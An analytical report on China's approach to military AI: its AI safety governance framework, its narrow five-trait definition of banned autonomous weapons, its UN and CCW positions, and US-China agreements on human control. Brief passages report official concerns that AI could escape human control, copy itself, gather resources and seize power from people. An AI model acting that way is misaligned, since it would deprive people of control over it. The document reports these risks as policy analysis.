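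Premier Li Qiang's report to the legislature that month called for "improving AI governance", the first such report to use language of this kind. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, stressed that AI must remain under people's control. The newsletter also describes warnings from three delegates about AI and cyberattacks. One of them, the chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, feared that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. All three wanted more use of AI in cyber defence.

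### The foreign ministry's initiative

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out what Beijing wants from other countries on AI. Its one sentence on military use asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be "prudent and responsible". The ministry did not explain what could go wrong otherwise.

In the sentence before it, the ministry asked countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. It gave more space to political interference and access to technology. It opposed using AI to spread disinformation or meddle in other countries' affairs, and objected to "technological monopolies" that disrupt the supply of AI. China's top domestic concerns, political control and foreign technology, are therefore also prominent in its diplomacy.

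### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official list of AI risks is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement the foreign ministry's initiative. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes TC260 as a channel through which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps its influence over AI policy.

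Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). Both versions are guidance rather than law.

The 2024 version divided risks into those that come from the technology itself, such as poor training data, and those that come from how people use it, such as fraud. The 2025 version added what China Daily calls "derivative" risks, such as mass unemployment, which affect society as a whole. It also has a scheme for grading risks by severity and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

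The drafters already listed loss of control as a risk in 2024, saying that AI might one day copy itself, gather resources and try to take power from people. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found greater concern about this in the revised version, along with an "unwavering focus" on the political risks of AI-generated content. The drafters' concern about loss of control is about AI in general. A more ordinary failure, such as an air-defence system shooting down an airliner by mistake, could start a war without any AI seeking power.

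The 2025 version also explains how AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A model may have learned the basic science from its training data, and a search tool attached to it can find more. According to the passage that China Daily quotes, "extremists or terrorists" could use such a system to design and produce weapons, which would raise "peace and security risks across all regions". The 2025 version therefore connects AI with international security, but it identifies criminals rather than governments as the danger.

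The Framework almost certainly does not govern the PLA. The AGORA policy database's entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) classifies the first version as applying mainly to the private sector and not to the government. A civilian standards committee also has no authority over the armed forces. The guidance could still affect the PLA indirectly, for instance if a company tests a model according to the Framework and later sells it to the military.

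### Who would write the PLA's rules?

The Central Military Commission would have to issue any rules for the PLA's AI. Xi, who asks officials for "controllable" AI, chairs the commission, so he could order the PLA to limit its weapons without persuading any other institution.

Outsiders know little about what the commission has ordered. In 2022 Xi signed regulations on testing and evaluating military equipment, but these cover equipment in general. The best-known public evidence on human control comes from defence ministry spokesmen, who insisted in 2023 and 2026 that people must stay in charge of AI weapons. Neither their statements nor the ethical principles that Chinese diplomats recommend to other countries specify who may authorise a drone to attack, or how often a weapon may misidentify a target in trials before the PLA rejects it.

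The PLA may still have internal rules. An army that buys weapons with complicated software needs some way to decide whether they work, and the PLA's own engineers have written at length about unreliable AI. But outsiders can't tell how strict the tests are, or whether anyone involved considers the risk of starting a war. Testing whether a drone hits the right ship also can't establish whether a government that owns a thousand such drones will be quicker to attack.

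### Which risks have policies behind them?

Xi's 2025 remarks on risk show how a phrase in a speech can become policy. Eleven months after he asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the five-year plan called for the same three things in almost the same words. The state planning agency then promised to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. Officials could cite Xi's words at each step, but they have no comparable public phrase from him about AI making war easier to start.

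| Risk | How prominent it is | What policy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Political and social stability | First in the white paper and in the plan's chapter on national security | Registration of algorithms, security assessments, campaigns against online rumours, a planned policy on AI and jobs |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Prominent in both of Xi's Politburo speeches | A national effort to develop chips, software and AI |
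| Cyber and data security | Separate passages in the white paper and the plan | Two national laws and a powerful regulator |
| Criminal misuse | Named in the 2023 initiative and in the Framework | Action against deepfakes and online fraud; guidance on weapons know-how |
| Loss of control | Covered by Xi's call for "controllable" AI; discussed in the Framework | Mostly guidance, with monitoring and emergency systems under development |
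| War | One general sentence on military AI in the 2023 initiative | No published limit on the PLA in these documents; a ban on exporting civilian drones for military use |

China's policies on political stability and foreign technology are the strongest. Companies must register certain algorithms, and regulators can punish companies that break content rules. The leadership has promised "extraordinary measures" for frontier technology, including AI, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Loss of control over AI has quickly become more prominent in official statements, but the measures against it are newer and looser. The legislature recently added AI safety provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, but it does not seem close to passing a comprehensive AI law.

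China's ban on exporting any civilian drone for military purposes is its nearest thing to a domestic policy on AI and war. In the white paper, the government presents the ban as the act of a responsible major country. If customs officers enforce it, the ban makes it harder for foreign armies to turn cheap Chinese drones into weapons. But it covers remotely operated drones as well as those with AI, and it does not limit how many drones the PLA may buy or when it may use them. The government also did not say that it imposed the ban because drones make war easier to start.

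### Why is war nearly absent?

One explanation is that the leadership leaves this risk to its diplomats. The foreign ministry wrote the only sentence on military AI in the 2023 initiative, and the passages on the subject in the November 2025 white paper on arms control are also meant largely for other countries. If this is right, the warnings are part of China's foreign policy, and no one at home is responsible for acting on them. Xi himself has discussed AI and war with American presidents, but those talks are also diplomacy.

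The other explanation is secrecy. Chinese law treats military matters separately. The Data Security Law, for example, leaves the protection of military data to rules made by the Central Military Commission. The commission has also not released the full text of its 2020 guidelines on joint operations. The leadership could be discussing the dangers of AI weapons regularly without mentioning them in a five-year plan, which is mainly an economic document.

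However, the government does announce in the five-year plan that it will speed up the development of unmanned forces, without mentioning the dangers. The leaders may see few dangers, or they may be keeping their concerns secret, since any government has reason to advertise its strength and hide its doubts.

Secrecy plausibly explains the missing PLA rules, since an enemy could learn from them how Chinese weapons behave. It doesn't explain the missing warning well, because China had already published that warning at the UN in 2016, and repeating it in a white paper would have revealed nothing about its weapons. The leaders more likely left it out because they did not consider it important, or because at home it would have raised the question of whether new weapons might tempt them into war as well.

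## What limits on autonomous weapons has China supported or resisted?

Since 2016 China has told other governments that it would support a treaty against some autonomous weapons. The ban its diplomats have described since 2018 would cover only weapons with five traits at once, and it is hard to see why an army would want such a weapon. China would leave each country to regulate the rest. A government could accept every limit China has proposed and still send machines to fight instead of soldiers, so these limits do little to reduce the danger Chinese diplomats described in 2016, that wars will break out more easily.

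### A ban on use but not on production

In their 2016 paper, the diplomats supported a binding protocol modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The 1995 protocol bans states from using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone else, but allows states to develop and build them. It is also a rare case of states banning a weapon before armies had used it widely, which probably appealed to diplomats discussing weapons that most states said did not exist yet.

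China's position was less clear in April 2018. Kania noticed that the paper it submitted that month no longer supported a binding protocol. Yet on 13 April, the last day of that month's meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' record of the meeting, lists China among four states that joined the call for a ban that week, bringing the total to 26. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any new law, so China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to ask for a ban.

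When the campaigners asked the Chinese delegates what they meant, the delegates replied that they would ban the use of these weapons, but not their development or production. Wareham kept China on the list but added an asterisk.

One practical reason to ban only the use of autonomous weapons is that a ban on developing or possessing them would be hard to check. Much of the software that lets a drone find a tank also has civilian uses, and an inspector can't tell from a drone's exterior whether it needs an operator. But a ban on use is hard to check too, because outsiders may not be able to tell after an attack whether a person or a program chose the target. A country with a large stockpile could also break the ban on the first day of a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans development, production and stockpiling as well as use, which makes a sudden breach harder.

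China's 2018 position is also narrower than its 2016 warning, which was about developing the weapons as well as using them. If the warning was right, a promise not to use them doesn't address the risks of developing them.

### The five traits of a banned weapon

In 2018 Chinese diplomats also proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by five traits. The table follows the version in China's (2022) working paper for the expert group.

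| Trait | What it means |
|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill |
| Full autonomy | Nobody intervenes in its task or controls it at any stage |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected |

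In 2018 China's diplomats used the five traits to define which weapons the talks covered, so a weapon that lacked any one of them did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2022 they used the same traits to divide autonomous weapons into two categories. Weapons with all five are "unacceptable", and the diplomats suggested banning them by treaty, again on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time, and armies must be able to use them within the law of war.

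The 2022 scheme is an improvement in one respect, because it also calls for rules on weapons outside the ban. But each country would choose those rules "based on their own national situation". The diplomats asked for training, ethical norms and self-restraint in research, and suggested that countries exchange experience. They opposed general prohibitions or restrictions, arguing that these could weaken countries' legitimate defence.

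Some weapons fit neither category. A missile that hunts for enemy radars and that nobody can recall after launch is not "unacceptable", because it attacks only radars and learns nothing, and so lacks two of the five traits. But it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. The diplomats did not explain what states should do about such a weapon. They also said the list was "not limited to" these five traits. If negotiators added a sixth and still required a weapon to have every trait, the ban would become narrower.

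### Would the ban cover a drone swarm?

Suppose a navy builds a swarm of 200 small drones to attack warships. An operator launches them towards an area of sea. The drones compare their camera images with stored images of enemy ships, divide the targets among themselves and attack without human approval. The operator can recall them by radio at any time, and their software does not change after they leave the factory.

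The swarm is lethal, because the drones carry explosives. Whether it is fully autonomous is arguable, because it chooses targets without human help, but an operator who can call it back still has some control. It lacks the other three traits, because the operator can stop it, it looks for particular ships instead of attacking whatever it finds, and it doesn't learn. The ban wouldn't cover it, since it has at most two of the five traits. It would count as acceptable if the navy could also show that the drones tell warships from ferries reliably enough to satisfy the law of war.

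If the enemy jams the radio, the operator can no longer recall the drones, so they arguably have three of the traits for the rest of the attack. The ban would still not cover them unless they also attacked fishing boats as readily as warships and taught themselves behaviour that their designers did not expect.

The casualty argument applies almost equally to both kinds of swarm. If the navy would expect to lose 50 sailors in a raid with crewed boats (an invented figure), it would expect to lose none with either the recallable swarm or the one with all five traits. Leaders may be even more tempted by the recallable swarm, because they can threaten an enemy with it and call it back if the enemy gives way, and they have less reason to fear that it will attack their own ships.

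A broader definition, such as the ICRC's, would cover the swarm but only partly address the concern that unmanned weapons make war easier to start. If a treaty banned every weapon that picks its own targets, the navy could still have 200 operators steer the drones by hand from shore without risking any sailors. It could replace fewer of its crews that way. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover ordinary drones, whether China or the campaigners drafted it.

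### Is the definition too narrow?

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, thinks the test suits China's own weapons programmes. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), he argues that requiring all five traits at once draws "a remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many of the autonomous weapons he believes China is developing. These weapons could still fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers or misjudge how much an attack would harm bystanders. If people only supervise such a weapon, it is also harder to say which commander is responsible when it kills the wrong people. Mako found the test unchanged in China's contributions to the expert group through 2025.

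The fourth trait, killing regardless of target, already makes a weapon illegal to use, because the law of war forbids armies to attack with a weapon that they cannot direct at a military target. A treaty limited to such weapons would make the rule more explicit but would prohibit very little that armies may now do.

In interviews with researchers, Chinese delegates to the expert group have denied that the definition is narrow. They argued that technology is advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Their point about oversight is reasonable, because jamming gives every army a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator, and such drones could well be impossible to recall.

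But the delegates' answer covers at most two or three of the five traits. A drone with no oversight would still fall outside the ban if it attacked only tanks or its software never changed. To show that the definition is not narrow, the delegates would have to explain why an army would also want its weapon to kill indiscriminately and develop in ways nobody expected. Their example suggests that they were thinking more about American weapons than the PLA's, although a ban would apply to both.

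Chinese diplomats could better defend a narrow ban by pointing out that the CCW needs every party's consent. A modest treaty that the great powers accept may protect more people than a strict one they ignore, and states could add to it later. The blinding-laser protocol was also modest. But Russia and the United States rejected any new law in 2018, so a narrow definition might not have won them over.

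The main safeguard on the weapons that China calls acceptable would be each country's own legal reviews. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges it to review whether a new weapon is lawful. Mako writes that China reveals very little about these reviews and that other major powers are similarly secretive. If the PLA had a swarm like the one above, outsiders could not tell whether its lawyers had reviewed the weapon or what error rate they had accepted.

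### A treaty when conditions are "mature"

China still says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but only under certain conditions. Mako quotes a 2024 Chinese statement that limited this support to "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025, Chinese diplomats told the General Assembly's First Committee that they would support negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning that states should first agree on a working description of the weapons and on what the treaty would cover.

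This is a sensible precaution up to a point, since states that sign a treaty without an agreed definition may each have different weapons in mind. Many governments would prefer to settle the definition during the negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the group's unfinished draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Wareham made a similar argument in 2018 about the meaning of human control. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions is a precedent, since states were still arguing over the definition in the final round of talks.

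Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single government can also keep conditions from maturing by rejecting every proposed definition. China could do this itself or let another country do it.

In September 2026 the expert group removed part of this obstacle when all 128 parties to the CCW, including China, agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Arab News, 2026). The parties could accept the text without promising a treaty, because the group's task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". By the end of the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW parties, slightly more than half of the 128.

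The September text did not fully meet China's conditions. Campaigners accused leading countries of stalling, and a definition that Russia, the United States and Austria could all accept probably left the hardest questions unresolved. But after September it was harder for any government to argue that negotiations had to wait because their subject was undefined.

### How China voted at the UN

The First Committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, and the votes show where governments stand when none of them has a veto.

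On 6 November 2025, 156 states voted for that year's UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. Mako reports that China abstained, while Russia and the United States voted against. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, proliferation and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". The last of these concerns is very close to a claim China made in 2016.

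China therefore passed up a chance to endorse its old warning alongside most of the world. It may still have believed the warning, because governments vote on whole resolutions, not single phrases. The same resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, which was reason enough to abstain for a government that wanted to wait for mature conditions. Still, if the fear of easier wars had mattered greatly to Beijing, it could have voted in favour and explained its reservations about timing, as governments often do.

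The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations library's catalogue entry lists China as an additional sponsor, but the list of sponsors probably belongs to a different resolution. It also includes Russia, which had voted against this one in committee, and sponsorship by China would mean it had reversed its position within a month.

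The committee went further on 29 October 2026, when it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, so China voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. Another abstention would mean its position had not changed, but a vote in favour would be a considerable shift, because the 2026 resolution asked for more than the one on which China had abstained a year earlier.

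### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Just Security (2026) explains that the Dutch wanted to discuss more than autonomous weapons and to include participants other than governments. They invited every state except Russia, which they excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine. The summits produce non-binding declarations that governments may endorse.

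China endorsed the first declaration, a short, general call to action that the United States and dozens of other countries also supported, but it did not endorse the longer "blueprint for action" in Seoul. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

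Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department, led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña. According to the ministry, he called on countries to keep weapons under human control and to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said that China would continue to integrate AI into its armed forces in line with global trends and its own security needs, but would not enter an AI arms race. He wanted the UN to play its due role in setting rules. This may be one reason China did not sign, since the summits take place outside the UN.

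Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, gave other reasons. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and thought the declaration did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that had developed the technology first. China was catching up quickly, Jin wrote, and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. Jin also wrote that the declaration was too general to deal with specific dangers such as autonomous weapons or misjudgment on the battlefield, and that compliance with rules on military AI is very hard to verify, so each country fears that its rivals will cheat.

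Jin's signed newspaper article is not an official explanation, but it is unusually frank about China's interest in keeping its options open. The complaint about vagueness is less convincing, because China asks countries in its own papers to be "prudent and responsible", which is no more precise. Jin also accused the United States of wanting to preserve "strategic ambiguity" about autonomous weapons, a phrase Kania had used about China in 2018.

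Signing the voluntary declaration would hardly have restricted the PLA, and a government loses some goodwill by refusing to sign one. China may have objected less to the content than to Western governments using it as a standard to judge China by. The United States also refused, which made China's refusal much less conspicuous.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's September text. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within one year.

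Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported negotiating a protocol, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the parties discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then considered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

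At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Under the final decision, the expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

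Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately wasting time, while the American delegates sought wording that everyone could accept, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Americans were nevertheless reluctant to agree to a binding treaty, and had suggested taking five years to sort out a mandate. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist.

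The *Guardian* listed China, along with Iran and European and NATO states, among those that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This is the best available evidence of China's position at the conference, but it is weak. "Willingness" could mean that China was ready to start negotiating in 2027, or that it repeated its usual formula about mature conditions. The list is also very broad. It includes NATO states, but the same account lists the NATO members France, Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Neither the summary nor Løvold quotes a Chinese delegate.

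If China did support a protocol, it risked little by doing so. Russia had opposed the agenda from the first day, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. China could therefore side with the majority knowing that no treaty would follow that week. China's support may still have been genuine, because a government that wanted a treaty would have acted the same way.

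The outcome also suits China's stated position. Settling the content before the legal form is roughly the order China has asked for since 2024, and China can still veto any definition of a banned weapon broader than its own. If Russia drops its objections before 2028, Chinese diplomats will have to say whether they would accept a treaty that covers a weapon like the recallable swarm.

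## What have China and the United States agreed about AI and war?

The Chinese and American governments have published one specific commitment on AI and war, a November 2024 agreement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, neither of which is specifically about weapons. The US Treasury Secretary has also described a broader promise about military decisions, but only in a television interview.

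### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Earlier that month Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, had asked China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done.

After the Geneva meeting, the White House said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second round.

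Biden and Xi made the promise Dean wanted six months later, when they met in Lima on 16 November. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's published account included the same commitment. It was a rare nuclear agreement, since China had suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

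The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, which would include judging whether a warning of attack is real. A leader who ordered a launch because faulty software had reported incoming missiles would not have broken the Lima statement. The statement also has no means of verification, and outsiders can't inspect either country's command system.

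In Lima the two presidents also said that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. Chinese diplomats had used this phrase in their papers since 2021, so Beijing conceded nothing by agreeing to it. The phrase also doesn't rule out any particular weapon.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that they signed nothing at that meeting. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. That claim "treats" the dialogue as a sign of China's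 strength more than of a shared danger.

Officials held the first round in September as part of their regular trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman who called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. The Geneva talks of 2024 had been under the foreign ministry. China's trade officials can discuss chips and commercial AI models, but they have no authority over the PLA, so they can't promise anything about how it will use drones.

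After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI.

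*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use this name. Yet the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the Trump administration may announce an agreement that the Chinese text doesn't confirm.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would have to give. An "AI incident" could be a program that breaks into a foreign company's network or a drone that fires on a ship. Cybersecurity officials would handle the first and military commanders the second, but the published texts don't specify who would answer a call.

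The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which is more relevant to war. China's list says they will conclude it "as soon as possible". That item doesn't mention AI, but the memorandum would presumably cover a crisis caused by a drone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

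China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a broader account of what the leaders had agreed. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he told reporters that the leaders would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but he did not define misuse. He also said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Chinese diplomats at the UN complain that the United States seeks such an advantage through military AI.

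### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their governments' accounts of what they said about AI differ considerably.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal, whereas the same account uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to improve relations in general. Beijing's drafters could have included human control in that sentence if Beijing had wanted to present it as an agreement.

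Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能). It doesn't mention weapons or military decisions, or whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. In the English version on the government's website, Xi warns of AI's "safety risks", while the version on Xinhua's own site has "security risks". Both English words translate 安全, so the choice between them isn't evidence that Xi was thinking about war.

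Both governments now say they are building a "relationship of strategic stability". The phrase comes from arms control, but here it describes the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and fraud, and it doesn't commit either country to limit its weapons.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" instead, and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

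Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the most specific claim the next day in an interview with CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later rephrased this, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

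These are different rules. Suppose an officer orders a blockade, and a swarm of drones then decides by itself which boats to sink. The officer has complied with the last rule because a person launched the major operation, but no person took part in the drones' decisions, which breaks the rule about "any" military decision. Even that rule only requires a person to be "involved", which could mean choosing the target or merely watching a screen.

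Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Xi may have agreed to this in private and preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as a military promise, which is plausible given how the White House had described the name "super intelligence" in September. China's defence ministry had already said publicly that people must stay in charge of AI weapons, so Xi would have had little reason to object to the principle. Bessent's account is decent evidence that the leaders discussed military AI, but weak evidence that China accepted an obligation.

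Neither government has since explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

### The unofficial dialogues

Scholars and former officials from the two countries have discussed military AI for longer than their governments have. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS at Tsinghua University began the main series of talks in October 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the series. Such unofficial meetings, known as "Track II", let participants test ideas without committing their governments.

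One group worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The trouble over "safety", "security" and "super intelligence" shows why a glossary is useful. If American officials take "human control" to mean that a person approves each attack, and Chinese officials take it to mean that a person can stop the weapon, they could agree to the same wording but still build different kinds of weapons.

The participants also discussed making some targets off limits to AI weapons. Nuclear command systems are an obvious candidate, because a country that loses contact with its missiles may think a nuclear attack has begun. Rivals could accept this rule out of self-interest, even in the middle of a war. But it would leave them free to use AI weapons against everything else, including the ships, reefs and airfields over which a war is more likely to start.

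Their third subject was crisis communication, meaning how one government should tell the other that a machine has malfunctioned, and what it should do next. The incident channel announced in 2026 resembles this idea, although the officials may not have taken it from the scholars. Allen and Fu had good access to their governments, but Bessent could have got the same idea from Cold War hotlines.

### Which dangers do these steps address?

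| Step | Form | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Published by both governments | A machine launching nuclear weapons by itself |
| "Prudent and responsible" military AI (2024) | Published by both governments | None in particular |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Published by both governments | Ignorance of the other side's worries and terms |
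| AI incident channel (2026) | Published by both governments, details missing | Misreading a malfunction as an attack |
| Military memorandum on crises (2026) | Planned | Escalation after a clash |
| Human involvement in major military operations (2026) | Bessent's oral account | A machine starting a war by itself |

The incident channel could help if a drone attacked by mistake. Suppose a crewless Chinese boat fires on an American ship that its software has misidentified. Beijing could call Washington, explain the error and order its other boats home before the Americans fire back.

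But a government that ordered the attack could make the same call. Imagine 100 such incidents, half of them accidents and half deliberate. If every government claims an accident, the victim still has even odds of being told the truth. Now suppose the two sides have agreed to hand over the boat's control records. If 45 of the 50 innocent governments do so, and only 5 of the 50 guilty ones manage to forge them, then a government that hands over records is telling the truth 90 per cent of the time. The channel would therefore be much more valuable if the two countries also agreed on what evidence to exchange, but they haven't announced any such agreement.

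An incident in 2023 shows both problems: one country may not believe the other's explanation, and a means of communication is no use if one side refuses to talk. A Chinese balloon with nobody aboard drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian craft blown off course, but Washington believed it was spying and shot it down on 4 February. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs that day, and China declined.

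Human control could keep machines from starting a war by themselves, but it does little to address China's 2016 warning that wars will break out more easily. Leaders who send crewless boats to seize a reef have made the decision themselves, without risking any of their own sailors. If officers also approved each shot, the attack would satisfy every version of Bessent's rule. The channel wouldn't stop them either, because there would be no accident to report.

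Both steps might even make a deliberate attack slightly more attractive. Leaders have less to fear from a small operation if they trust their machines to obey and can call the other capital if things go wrong. That added risk is probably worth accepting to avoid accidental wars, but preventing accidents does not make deliberate attacks less likely.

### What would replace the restraint of casualties?

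A measure aimed at this problem would have to cover remotely operated weapons as well as autonomous ones. It could either limit what a government can do without risking its soldiers, or make the government face some other consequence for attacking that way.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, proposed limits of the first kind when it was founded in 2009. Its members worried that unmanned weapons could lower the threshold of armed conflict. Besides a ban on armed autonomous systems, they wanted governments to discuss limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated ones, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states.

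China and the United States could, for example, agree to keep armed unmanned boats and aircraft 100 kilometres from a disputed reef. A government that wanted to seize the reef would then have to send sailors or break the agreement openly. If it did send sailors, more people could die, so the limit would save lives only if it prevented enough clashes to make up for the deadlier ones. It would also hamper a weaker country that relied on cheap drones to defend itself.

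Two American presidents have claimed to need less permission from Congress to use force when few Americans are in danger. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats, which it carried out largely with drones.

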